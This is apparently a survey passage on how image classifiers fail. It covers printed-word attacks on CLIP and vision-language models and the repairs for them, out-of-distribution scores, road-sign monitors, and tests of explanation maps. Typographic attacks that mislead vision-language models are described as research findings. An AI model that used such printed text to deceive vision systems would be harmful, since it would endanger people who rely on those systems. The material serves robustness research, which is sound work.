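They then printed words at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured what share of each head's attention to the patches went to the words. They switched heads off one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring head. They skipped any that didn't help, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures had fallen by a full percentage point. They switched off at most 10.1% of a model's heads.

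They also adjusted the chosen heads' attention to the patches gradually, instead of only switching the heads off. The printed word determined the label more often as this attention increased and less often as it decreased. This is much better evidence of a cause than finding a unit that merely responds to the word.

### What the repairs gain and cost

The repair improved accuracy on pictures with misleading words by up to 22 percentage points on one ImageNet-based test and 31 on a set of real photographs. Accuracy on ordinary pictures usually changed by less than one point, and the largest loss was 1.74 points, on photographs of aircraft. Hufe and colleagues also tested a CLIP-based model for diagnosing skin cancer. Misleading words lowered its accuracy by up to 22%, and the repair recovered up to 19.3%.

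Hufe and colleagues needed labelled pictures to choose which heads to switch off. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*. They broke each head's output into recurring patterns and looked at which pictures triggered each one. Pictures that trigger a pattern for Siamese cats look alike, but those that trigger a pattern for a piece of lettering have little else in common. Heads dominated by patterns that dissimilar pictures trigger probably process text.

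The table gives their results, averaged over five versions of CLIP. The last column averages the results on three collections of objects with misleading words on them. Defense-Prefix, an earlier repair, leaves the vision network unchanged and learns an artificial word to put before each label.

| Repair | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy with misleading words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.5% | 51.9% |
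| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 66.4% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.9% |
| Liu and colleagues, heads always off | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| Liu and colleagues, heads off only when unusually active | 81.4% | 71.0% |

Defense-Prefix further supports the objection about wording, since it gains 14.5 points by changing only the text side and doesn't require knowing what the note says. The repairs to the vision network gain more, at least in Liu and colleagues' versions. Hufe and colleagues' own figures for Dyslexify, from a larger dataset, average 70.5% in the last column, so the gap between the two methods may be smaller than it looks.

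The last row uses a conditional repair. Liu and colleagues recorded how strongly each chosen head normally acts on pictures without text, and switched a head off only when its activity exceeded that level by a set margin. The averages don't show the benefit, but the largest model lost 2.9 points on ordinary pictures when the heads were always off and 0.4 points with the conditional repair.

No fix removed the problem entirely, and all make CLIP less sensitive to words that may be useful. A model that reads road signs needs those words, and switching off the text-processing heads would work against Ma and colleagues' proposal to make detectors rely more on words.

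### Words and newer models

Many larger vision-language models pass the output of a vision network like CLIP's to a language model. Dyslexify may help these models less because, as Hufe and colleagues acknowledge, it protects only the summary. The models often also use the numbers for the individual patches, which can still carry information about the word.

Asking for more detail helps to some extent. Cheng and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, multiple-choice questions about pictures. Printing a wrong answer on the picture cut its accuracy from 87.3% to 45.2%. When the prompts told the model to describe the visual details before answering, accuracy with the misleading words rose to 74.0%, still below its score on clean pictures.

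Handwriting on real objects has similar effects. For *SCAM* (2025), researchers photographed objects with unrelated words on sticky notes and found that the words could mislead both CLIP-type models and larger vision-language models. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, reports that accuracy fell by 26% on average across the 99 models in the SCAM benchmark, and that the weakness persists across model sizes. It also describes earlier work in which natural-looking text in real surroundings misled leading models of the time.

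Most of these results come from older models. The leading models of late 2026 probably make this mistake less often and can usually describe both an object and the writing on it. Smaller models, including those that fit in a robot or a car, are likely to remain more vulnerable. Better reading alone would not stop a model from mistaking a correctly spelled road sign on clothing, such as the one on Carr's T-shirt, for a real sign.

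## Scores that flag an unfamiliar object, and when they fail

A wrong label on an apple or a shirt does less harm if the system detects that the picture is unfamiliar and ignores the label. Researchers have proposed many scores for detecting this, and most use numbers that the classifier computes anyway. The procedure is nearly always the same:

1. Engineers choose a formula that turns each picture into one number, the OOD score.
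2. They compute the score for a few thousand familiar pictures that they kept out of training.
3. They set a threshold that most of these pictures pass, commonly 95% of them.
4. In use, the system computes the score for each new picture. If the picture passes, the system uses the classifier's label. If it doesn't, the system discards the label or sends the picture to a person or a slower model.

Engineers can set the threshold this way without any unfamiliar pictures, which helps because nobody can collect every object that might appear beside a road. They then know that the system will reject about 5% of familiar pictures, but not how many unfamiliar ones it will accept. Discarding a label can also be unsafe, because some of the rejected pictures will show real stop signs.

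Scores that work on a finished classifier are called post-hoc, while other methods change the training itself. According to *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), post-hoc scores need no retraining or unfamiliar examples, and they leave the classifier's accuracy on familiar pictures unchanged.

### Four scores

The simplest score is the softmax confidence, which papers call the maximum softmax probability:

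$$S_{\text{conf}}(x) = \max_k p_k$$

A low score suggests that the picture is unfamiliar. According to Li and colleagues, this and other simple scores are still highly competitive with newer methods, even on the more sophisticated benchmarks.

The energy score uses the logits directly. *BootOOD* (2025) describes it as the log-sum-exp of the logits, which means

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

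Many papers put a minus sign in front and call the result the energy, so that familiar pictures have low energy. Without the minus sign, a high score means familiar. The formula for the softmax gives a useful identity:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = z_{\max} - \log p_{\max}$$

When the confidence is close to 100%, the last term is close to zero, so the energy score nearly equals the top logit. The energy score therefore depends on how high the logits are, whereas confidence depends only on the gaps between them.

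The Mahalanobis distance uses the features instead. Writing $h(x)$ for a picture's features, $\mu_c$ for the average features of the training pictures with label $c$, and $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together, the score is

$$D(x) = \min_c \, (h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \, \Sigma^{-1} \, (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

A high value means that the picture is far from the average of every label. The matrix gives more weight to differences in features that vary little among familiar pictures. Suppose that in the three-feature classifier invented earlier, real stop signs average 2 for red, lettering and octagon, and each feature varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.5. The plain red shirt scores 2, 2 and 0, so its octagon score is four standard deviations below average and $D$ is 16. If snow and branches often hid the outlines of real signs,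 the standard deviation for the octagon might be 1, and $D$ would be 4.

A nearest-neighbour distance compares the picture with individual training pictures:

$$d_k(x) = \lVert \tilde h(x) - \tilde h_{(k)} \rVert$$

Here $\tilde h(x)$ is the feature list rescaled to length 1, and $\tilde h_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest list to it among those stored from training. Choosing a $k$ above 1 prevents a single odd training picture from making an odd object seem familiar. This score makes no assumption about how the training pictures are arranged. If stop signs form two groups, one by day and one by night, their average lies between the groups, where there may be no training pictures. An object there would have a small Mahalanobis distance but a large nearest-neighbour distance. The drawback is that the system has to store and search the training features.

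### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has the same three labels as before (stop sign, yield sign and speed limit) but different weights. It receives images of a real stop sign, a plain red shirt and a shirt with a well-printed stop sign on it.

| Picture | Logits | Confidence | Energy score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real stop sign | 16, 12, 11 | 97.6% | 16.02 |
| Plain red shirt | 6, 2, 1 | 97.6% | 6.02 |
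| Shirt with a printed stop sign | 15.5, 11.5, 10.5 | 97.6% | 15.52 |

The gaps between the logits are the same in every row, so confidence can't distinguish the three pictures. If 95% of familiar signs have an energy score above 12, the energy test rejects the plain shirt, but the printed shirt passes both tests. It would probably pass a distance test too, since a good print has nearly the same colour, lettering and outline as a real sign. Detecting the printed shirt requires information from outside the sign, such as whether the scene makes sense.

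The energy score can also fail on the plain shirt. If stronger red and larger letters tripled the shirt's logits to 18, 6 and 3, its energy score would be 18, higher than the real sign's. Growing logits also explain Hein and colleagues' result that confidence climbs towards 100%. A distance score would be more likely to catch this shirt, because its features would be far from those of any training picture.

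### Reading AUROC and the false-alarm rate

AUROC measures how well a score separates familiar from unfamiliar pictures, without depending on a threshold. Suppose three familiar pictures have energy scores of 16, 14 and 9, and three unfamiliar ones have 6, 8 and 15.5. The unfamiliar picture has the lower score in seven of the nine possible pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar picture, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78.

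A working system has to use one threshold, so papers also report how many errors occur at the threshold that 95% of familiar pictures pass. They usually call this figure the false positive rate, but define "positive" differently. Li and colleagues count a familiar picture as positive, so their false positives are unfamiliar pictures that the system accepts. Others count an alarm as positive, so their false positives are familiar pictures that the system rejects. Below, "missed" means that the system accepted an unfamiliar picture, and "false alarm" means that it rejected a familiar one.

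A false-alarm rate of 5% is high for a car. If the car examines ten sign-like objects a second, it will raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. Most alarms will also be false, because unfamiliar objects are rare. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 objects are unfamiliar and the system flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 familiar ones, or 4,995. Fewer than one alarm in fifty is genuine, even though a score with these rates would have an excellent AUROC.

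### Training with examples of outliers

Engineers can also train a classifier to be unsure about unfamiliar pictures. In a method called outlier exposure, they collect pictures of things that aren't on the list of labels and add a second term to the quantity that training minimises. Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) describe the method in *HALO*, and Li and colleagues write it as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[\text{CE}(p(x), y)\big] + \alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\text{CE}(p(x'), u)\big]$$

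CE is the cross-entropy, a measure of how far the classifier's probabilities are from the target. For a familiar picture $x$, the target is its label $y$. For an outlier $x'$, the target $u$ is an equal probability for every label. $\alpha$ sets how much the outliers count. With three labels, the cross-entropy for an outlier is lowest, at 1.10, when each label gets a third. It is 3.02 for the plain red shirt, which got 97.6% for "stop sign", so training on such shirts would lower the classifier's confidence on them.

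Li and colleagues tested this on a network that recognises ten kinds of everyday object. Training with outliers improved detection on most collections of unfamiliar objects, though not on handwritten digits, which probably looked too different from the outliers. It also reduced the network's accuracy on familiar objects in altered pictures, such as blurred or foggy ones, by more than 10%. This is a serious drawback for a car, which needs to recognise stop signs in fog.

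The choice of outliers matters a great deal. Masana, Ruiz and colleagues (2018), in *Metric Learning for Novelty and Anomaly Detection*, trained a network on the same ten kinds of object and used photographs of house numbers as outliers. The network learned to place pictures with the same label close together in feature space and to keep the outliers away from all of them. Its AUROC was 0.999 for house numbers but only 0.662 for a varied collection of photographs that it hadn't trained on. A rival method, trained with the same outliers, scored 0.318 on those photographs, worse than guessing. Li and colleagues' network with an extra "something else" label had the same limitation.

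An attacker can also alter a picture slightly to change its OOD score, so that an unfamiliar object passes or the system rejects a familiar one. Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained a detector with both kinds of altered picture. On the datasets in OpenOOD, a shared benchmark for detection methods, its AUROC beat that of the next-best attack-resistant method by 3.15 points out of 100 on ordinary pictures and by an average of 7.07 under attack. They chose the alterations pixel by pixel, so the results don't directly cover stickers or printed shirts.

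### Results on large benchmarks

Benchmarks divide unfamiliar pictures into near and far. For a classifier of dogs, a new breed is near and a handwritten digit is far. According to *BootOOD*, large evaluations show that post-hoc scores often stop improving when the unfamiliar objects resemble the familiar ones.

The errors can be large, as Li and colleagues found when they tested 14 ImageNet classifiers. For three of these networks, the table gives the share of unfamiliar pictures missed when the threshold is set so that 95% of familiar pictures pass. ImageNet-OOD contains objects that aren't among the 1,000 labels, and Textures contains close-ups of surfaces. The table uses the top logit in place of the energy score because the two are nearly equal when confidence is high.

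| Network | ImageNet-OOD, confidence | ImageNet-OOD, top logit | Textures, confidence | Textures, top logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 80.4% | 66.2% | 54.4% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 69.6% | 71.0% | 55.1% | 46.8% |
| ViT-G/14 DINOv2 | 56.2% | 44.8% | 48.0% | 34.4% |

Across all 14 networks and three collections, confidence missed 66.5% of unfamiliar pictures on average. The largest network did best but still missed nearly half of the new objects. The top logit beat confidence on textures for all three networks, but on new objects only for the largest. An engineer therefore needs to know which kind of unfamiliar picture a benchmark contains before using it to choose a score.

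### Results on road signs

Detection works better on some sets of road signs. Masana and colleagues split the sign types in a large Chinese collection into three groups. They trained on half of the types, tested with 30% as unfamiliar signs, and reserved the other 20% as possible outliers. They kept very similar signs, such as all the speed limits, in the same group. The test also included patches of background, because a sign detector sometimes passes these to the classifier by mistake.

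They compared their distance method with ODIN, a post-hoc method that slightly alters the picture and divides the logits by a large number before the softmax.

| Method | AUROC, unseen signs | Unseen signs missed | Background patches missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ODIN | 0.978 | 8.74% | 22.42% |
| Distance, no outliers in training | 0.988 | 5.23% | 0.25% |
| Distance, background patches as outliers | 0.978 | 8.65% | 0.01% |

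Training with background patches almost eliminated errors on such patches but increased the share of unseen signs missed. The distance method labelled familiar signs about as accurately as the ordinary classifier. On the ten everyday objects, though, a version of it labelled only 54% correctly, compared with about 80% for ordinary classifiers, so good detection can reduce accuracy.

The grouping also made the task easier. When Masana and colleagues divided the signs at random, a left-turn sign could be familiar and its mirror image unfamiliar. AUROC fell to 0.935–0.942 for ODIN and the distance method without outliers, and both missed about 21% of unseen signs. A sign classifier used abroad would probably encounter many unfamiliar signs that closely resemble familiar ones.

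Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*. They trained a small network on German signs, used Belgian signs as the unfamiliar ones, and tested three monitors. The first reconstructed each picture, the second checked whether the network's internal numbers stayed within the range seen in training, and the third was ODIN. Their Matthews correlation coefficients, on which 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection, were 0.01, 0.23 and 0.03 respectively.

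They also tested monitors that could cancel the classifier's labels on familiar German signs. The classifier alone scored 0.96 on the same scale, and adding a monitor lowered this to between 0.50 and 0.64 because the monitors cancelled many correct labels.

ODIN achieved an AUROC of 0.978 in one study and almost no success in the other. The threshold is probably part of the reason. Ferreira and colleagues set it at the lowest confidence that any training picture received, which should have let almost every familiar sign through, yet ODIN flagged 99% of them. A score can rank pictures well and still be useless with a bad threshold. Masana and colleagues also used a much larger network. And because European countries share many sign designs, the German classifier could presumably label some of the "unfamiliar" Belgian signs correctly. The poor results show how badly a complete monitor can perform,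 but ODIN's score may still be informative.

### A 2026 system that can answer "unknown"

The small in-vehicle computer that labelled a decorative blue board as a direction sign can also output "unknown". *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that the system labelled 37.05% of signs correctly in a video of unfamiliar signs, compared with 75.33% in dense city traffic. Some of the unfamiliar signs were types covered by its 41 labels but had unusual materials or lettering, and others had no matching label. The detector still found many of the signs, so most of the loss came from the classifier.

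The "unknown" label worked in some cases. The system gave it to one unfamiliar directional board with 91% confidence. In a separate video shot in rain, drops on the lens spread a vehicle's brake light into a round red blur. The detector boxed the blur as a possible sign, and the system labelled it "unknown" with 83% confidence. The system labelled two other unfamiliar boards "direction", but with only 50% and 52% confidence.

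Those two weak labels would have done less damage than the decorative board's 89%. The system looks at the last five labels for each object and locks one in if it occurs at least three times with an average confidence above 60%. It then replaces that label only if another occurs frequently and has clearly higher confidence. Locking keeps a real sign's label from flickering and raised accuracy by about ten percentage points in city traffic. But it also preserves high-confidence mistakes, so the decorative board would probably stay labeled as a direction sign until it left the picture.

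The paper concludes that the system can't reliably decline to label unseen kinds of sign, and suggests adding an energy score or a distance score, but doesn't test either. These scores might not help with the decorative board, because an object with nearly all the right features usually has a high logit and a short distance to the training data.

### The objection that the scores don't measure origin

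Li and colleagues argue that the whole approach is flawed and that a better formula cannot fix it. They think detection should establish whether a picture came from a different distribution than the training data. Confidence and energy scores instead measure how strongly the classifier favours its labels, and distance scores measure how unusual the picture's features are. Either kind of score can be normal for an unfamiliar picture and abnormal for a familiar one.

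Their simplest example is a network trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which labelled about 95% of test pictures of these correctly. When they used the Mahalanobis distance to detect pictures of dogs, the AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the features of dogs almost entirely overlapped those of cats. Fur and ears are enough to tell a cat from a truck, so the network didn't need to learn features that separate cats from dogs.

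The same thing could happen with the red shirt. If red and lettering were enough to separate stop signs from the other signs on the list, the network might never learn a feature for the octagon. The shirt and the sign would then have the same features, and all four scores would accept the shirt, since each is computed from those features. The Mahalanobis distance in the earlier example was 16 only because the invented classifier had an octagon feature.

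Confidence can also be low for familiar photographs. A photograph of a desk may show a keyboard, a mouse and a screen, all of which are ImageNet labels, so a good classifier should split its confidence among them. Li and colleagues found that familiar photographs with several correct labels had much lower confidence than other familiar photographs. When they used confidence to separate only these multi-label photographs from unfamiliar objects, the AUROC fell to about 0.6. ImageNet classifiers often gave very high confidence to pictures of stripes, which match none of their labels.

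### A detector allowed to see the outliers

To find out how much of the error any method could avoid, Li and colleagues trained a detector on features from both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, then tested it on new examples of each. Engineers building a real system couldn't do this, because they wouldn't have the unfamiliar pictures. Even so, the detector couldn't fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, and for the largest network they tested, its AUROC was more than 5 percentage points below perfect. They call this error irreducible, because the features of some familiar and unfamiliar pictures are indistinguishable. That claim is slightly too strong, since their detector was linear and a more flexible one might find differences that it missed.

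A larger part of the error arose because the features often mixed useful information with many irrelevant numbers. When the researchers used the unfamiliar pictures to select the most useful combinations of features, the Mahalanobis distance improved by more than ten percentage points on average. But the combinations that were best for detecting new objects made the distance worse at detecting textures and wildlife, so an engineer can't tell which features to use without knowing what kinds of unfamiliar pictures will appear.

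They also examined several proposed remedies:

- Adding confidence and distance together helped some networks on textures but gave no consistent gain elsewhere.
- Measuring disagreement among many plausible versions of a classifier has a more basic problem. As the familiar training data grow, the versions agree more, including about unfamiliar pictures. In their test, detection became worse with more data.
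- A generative model can estimate how probable a picture is among familiar ones, but that is only half of what detection needs.

The last point follows from Bayes' rule. The odds that a picture $x$ is unfamiliar are

$$\frac{P(\text{unfamiliar} \mid x)}{P(\text{familiar} \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid \text{unfamiliar})}{p(x \mid \text{familiar})} \times \frac{P(\text{unfamiliar})}{P(\text{familiar})}$$

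A model of familiar pictures gives only $p(x \mid \text{familiar})$. Li and colleagues illustrate why this is a limitation with a collection of 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is a hundred times rarer than each cat breed. A model that has learned these frequencies will assign every dog a much lower probability than any cat, although both are familiar.

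### How much of the objection survives

Defenders of the scores can fairly point out that the dog example uses a network with three labels, and that a network that has to separate a thousand kinds of object learns far more features. Li and colleagues' own data support this. Among the 54 ImageNet classifiers they compared, the more accurate ones were generally better at detecting unfamiliar objects. They also accept that training on large and varied data helps, and that outlier exposure usually improves detection of new kinds of object.

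A score can also be useful without measuring whether an image comes from the training distribution. It works if unfamiliar objects usually have low logits or distant features, as the Chinese signs did. An image's origin also isn't quite the right test for whether a car should use a label. A stop sign photographed through a new model of camera comes from a different distribution, but the label is still right, so the car should use it. Li and colleagues agree that many systems should aim to handle such changes instead of flagging them.

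Some of the improvement from larger training sets arises because the networks have already trained on the supposedly unfamiliar objects. The pictures in ImageNet-OOD come from a bigger collection, ImageNet-21K, and networks trained on that collection detected them much better. An engineer worried about shirts can therefore add shirts to the training data, but this is little help with objects that nobody thought of.

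The objection therefore rules out a guarantee, but the scores still have some value. A rejection is some evidence that an object is unfamiliar, while an acceptance is much weaker evidence that it is familiar, especially if the object shares its colours and shapes with a label on the list. Li and colleagues don't offer a replacement. The most natural fix they discuss is adding a label for everything else, but they give autonomous driving as a setting where the examples for that label could never be representative enough.

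### When detection is learnable at all

Theorists have studied whether any method could learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. The early results were mostly negative, which was hard to reconcile with the good scores on some benchmarks. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) partly explain the discrepancy in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* by working out which assumptions make the task possible.

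In this model, a learner draws examples from a familiar distribution $D_{\text{in}}$, then has to sort a mixture of inputs from $D_{\text{in}}$ and an unseen distribution $D_{\text{out}}$. The task is uniformly learnable if some fixed number of examples is enough for any pair of distributions that the assumptions allow. It is non-uniformly learnable if a finite number is always enough but depends on the distributions, so it can't be stated in advance.

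| Assumption about familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They never overlap | No | No |
| A gap of known size separates them | Yes | Yes, if the familiar inputs span a limited range |
| They never overlap, and the density of one kind varies smoothly | Yes | Yes, if the familiar inputs span a limited range |
| They never overlap, and the familiar inputs fill a region without dents or holes | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
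| As in the previous row, and the familiar inputs have a continuous distribution | Yes | No |

The first row may be surprising, because a perfect rule exists whenever familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. But the rule is hard to find from a finite set of examples. Unfamiliar inputs could lie in the gaps between the examples, and without a further assumption, the examples don't determine which gaps are safe.

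If the learner knows that every unfamiliar input is more than a distance $\tau$ from every familiar one, then it knows that any input within $\tau$ of a training example is familiar. It can accept those inputs without error and reject the rest. It rejects fewer familiar inputs as the training examples fill in the space. This rule is a nearest-neighbour score with $k = 1$ and a threshold of $\tau$, so the theory justifies that score, provided the gap exists.

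Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may work because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties of this kind. The gap is plausible for a red shirt and a real sign, as long as the features record the difference. It is much less plausible for the printed shirt, because a close crop of a good print may be almost identical to a close crop of a real sign. In that case, even the assumption in the first row is false, and no number of familiar examples can separate the two. The system needs a different input, such as a wider view.

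### Maps of the unfamiliar region

An OOD score is a single number for the whole image, so it doesn't show which part is unfamiliar. Pohland and Tomlin (2024) point out in *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image* that this limits how well a system can respond. For example, an unknown object in the road and an odd cloud might produce the same score but require different actions.

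They begin with what they call a competency score, an estimate of the chance that the classifier's label is right. It multiplies two probabilities:

$$C(x) \geq P(\text{label correct} \mid x, \text{familiar}) \times P(\text{familiar} \mid x)$$

The second probability is estimated from Mahalanobis distances. If a plain red shirt had a first probability of 97.6% and a second of 5%, its competency score would be 4.9%. If the printed shirt had probabilities of 97.6% and 95%, its score would be 92.7%.

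When the score is low, they look for the region responsible in one of five ways:

- **Cropping:** divide the picture into a grid and compute the score for each cell alone.
- **Masking:** hide everything except one segment, such as a patch of uniform colour, and compute the score again.
- **Perturbation:** alter one segment and check whether the score for the whole picture rises.
- **Gradients:** calculate how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly, and average the results over each segment.
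- **Reconstruction:** hide one segment and use a second network to fill it in from the classifier's features. A large difference from the original suggests that the segment is unfamiliar.

To test the maps, Pohland and Tomlin marked by hand which pixels showed things missing from the training data. They used three datasets, covering unfamiliar objects, unseen classes and unexplored parts of an environment. The gradient and reconstruction methods did best, and both were fast enough that they might be useful in an autonomous system.

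Such a map is a useful start on a diagnosis. If a car stopped for a man in a red shirt and the map marked his chest, an engineer would know where to look. But the map shows why the competency score is low, which may be unrelated to why the classifier assigned its label. If the man were also wearing a strange hat, the map could mark the hat even though only the red shirt had raised the logit for "stop sign".

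The system also makes a map only when the score is low. The printed shirt scored 92.7%, so it would pass without a map, and the decorative blue board might too. These errors most need a diagnosis because the system gives no warning of them.

Even a saliency map that marks the right region doesn't show which feature there produced the label. The chest of a shirt has colour, lettering, folds and perhaps an outline, and any of them could be responsible. To test them separately, an engineer could recolour the shirt, then restore the colour and blur the letters, and record how far the logit for "stop sign" falls each time.

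## Explanation tools tested on classifiers with known faults

An OOD score won't flag a familiar picture that a classifier labels correctly for a bad reason. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2021), Carter, Jain and colleagues searched for such cases and found that an ImageNet classifier could still recognise a traffic light and a street sign from scattered pixels of sky alone.

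### Removing pixels until little is left

Their method looks for a small set of pixels $S$ that is enough for the original label $c$:

$$f_c(x_S) \geq \tau$$

Here $x_S$ is the picture with every pixel outside $S$ hidden, $f_c$ is the probability of the label, and $\tau$ is a threshold such as 99%. The search has four steps:

1. Hide each visible pixel in turn, by giving it an average value, and record the confidence.
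2. Permanently hide the pixel whose loss hurts the confidence least.
3. Repeat until every pixel is hidden.
4. Bring pixels back, starting with the last one hidden, until the confidence reaches the threshold.

A picture of 32 by 32 pixels needs about 525,000 classifications. Inception-v3, the ImageNet classifier in this study, takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, which would need about four billion. For these larger pictures, the researchers used the gradient, which estimates the effect of every pixel in a single pass, and hid many pixels at a time. The resulting sets of pixels are still sufficient but may be larger than necessary.

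The first tests used networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of object. The table gives the results for one type of network, ResNet18. The last column is for new networks trained only on pictures reduced in the same way.

| Pictures | Accuracy, trained on whole pictures | Accuracy, trained on pictures like these |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| 5% of pixels, chosen by the search | 94.8% | 95.0% |
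| 5% of pixels, chosen at random | 10.1% | 51.3% |

The networks did nearly as well with 51 well-chosen pixels as with all 1,024, and were on average slightly more confident with the 51. Four people who tried to name the objects from similar sets of pixels were right 19% of the time, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

Inception-v3 needed, on average, 9.1% of the pixels in an ImageNet picture to reach 90% confidence. Across 1,000 pictures, these pixels lay mostly along the borders, although the object is usually near the middle. For a pizza, they traced the plate and the table, and for a giant panda, they included bamboo.

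Ordinary test accuracy did not reveal this because the test pictures came from the same source as the training pictures. If photographs of traffic lights tend to have sky along the top in both sets, a network that relies on the sky scores well. Testing on new pictures exposes a network that has memorised its training pictures, but not one that relies on a spurious cue common to both sets. Carter and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that did well in tests by detecting rulers, which doctors had placed beside spots they already suspected.

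### How far to trust the border result

A set of pixels that is enough for the network to assign a label isn't necessarily what it relies on when given the whole image. Inception-v3 may use both the traffic light and the sky, and the search happened to keep the sky.

On CIFAR-10, Carter and colleagues' faster, gradient-based search favoured pixels at the edges of the picture more than their slow search had. As they point out, both sets of pixels are sufficient, but the concentration along the borders is still partly a result of the search method.

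Retraining on the chosen pixels was meant to show that they carry real patterns in the data. But the network that chose the pixels had access to the whole picture, so its choice of positions could itself reveal the label, which weakens this evidence. A second ResNet18, trained on the same whole pictures, correctly classified only 25.8% of the first one's pixel sets, so the sets evidently contain something specific to the network that chose them, which a new network can learn. Random pixels still gave 51% accuracy, so scattered pixels do carry a lot of information that people can't use.

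As a remedy, the researchers hid a random fifth of the pixels during both training and use. ResNet18's accuracy fell by one point on ordinary pictures but rose from 75.1% to 80.4% on blurred, noisy or otherwise damaged ones.

MIT EECS's *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models* suggests applying the search to a car's stop-sign recogniser. If a tree branch were enough for the recogniser to report a stop sign, the car might stop where it shouldn't. If red and a few white strokes were enough, engineers running the search would know to expect errors on shirts before anyone wore one in front of a car.

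### How attribution maps are computed

An attribution map gives every pixel a number for its importance to a label, usually displayed as colours over the picture. The common methods differ in how they get the number:

- **Gradient**, also called saliency, calculates how much the label's logit would change if the pixel changed slightly. SmoothGrad averages this over many noisy copies of the picture. Guided Backpropagation discards negative signals while tracing the change back through the network.
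- **Integrated Gradients** adds up gradients along a path from a blank picture $x'$ to the real one $x$.
- **Grad-CAM** uses a late layer, whose cells each cover a large part of the picture, so its maps are coarse blobs.
- **Occlusion** covers one square of the picture at a time and records how far the logit falls.

For pixel $i$, Integrated Gradients computes

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

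The three-label classifier invented earlier shows how the methods can give different results. Its "stop sign" logit was twice the red score, plus the lettering score, plus twice the octagon score. The red shirt scored 2 for red, 2 for lettering and 0 for octagon.

| Method | Red | Lettering | Octagon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients, starting from zero | 4 | 2 | 0 |
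| Occlusion, setting each to zero | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The gradient is as large for the octagon as for the red, even though the shirt has no octagon, because adding one would raise the score just as fast. The other two methods divide up the shirt's actual score. Those two agree here only because the score is a simple sum. In a deep network, the effect of one pixel depends on the others, so all the methods can give different maps.

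A fair test of explanation maps needs a classifier whose real reasons are already known. Asking people which map looks best is not enough. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that a user who expects a map to mark the object may reject one that correctly marks a shortcut.

### Maps when nobody suspects the cue

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained classifiers with known faults by adding a spurious cue to the training pictures for one label. For a task that estimated a child's developmental stage from a hand X-ray, they pasted a hospital tag onto the X-rays of every child before puberty. The other tasks used knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and the other cues were a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They called a model faulty if, when the cue was added to other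 pictures, it gave them the label paired with the cue more than 85% of the time, and sound if it did so less than 10% of the time.

They then scored how closely the attribution maps of tagged pictures matched the tag's true location. A score of 1 is a perfect match, above 0.75 is high, and 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate.

| Task and method | Model that relies on the tag | Model that ignores the tag |
| --- | --- | --- |
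| Hand X-rays, gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Hand X-rays, Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Dogs, gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dogs, Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag nearly as much when the model didn't rely on it as when it did. For dogs, the gradient maps of the sound model matched the tag slightly better than those of the faulty model. An engineer who saw only one of these maps could not tell whether the model was faulty. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone looking for it.

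*Feature salience* (2026) offers a likely reason for the false alarms. It found that attribution maps highlight whatever stands out visually, whether or not it helps with the task, and a printed tag stands out. This may also explain some well-known successes. A map may mark a brain lesion because the lesion contrasts with the surrounding tissue, so the paper calls for rechecking earlier results.

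Someone who doesn't suspect the tag may examine only pictures without it. To simulate this, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of faulty and sound models on untagged pictures, and concluded that the maps gave no clear warning of the fault. For three of the four methods, the two models' maps were only weakly similar. But separately trained networks can differ for many reasons, and the maps can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture.

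They also asked 200 people to rate whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a model before, and some were warned about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings. TCAV measures how sensitive a label is to a concept that the user names, such as stripes. Influence functions identify the training pictures that most affected an answer.

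| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had been warned and used TCAV rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, all three tools lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3, so the summary that explanations were ineffective is a little harsh. But a 3 means undecided, and influence functions lowered the sound model's rating just as much.

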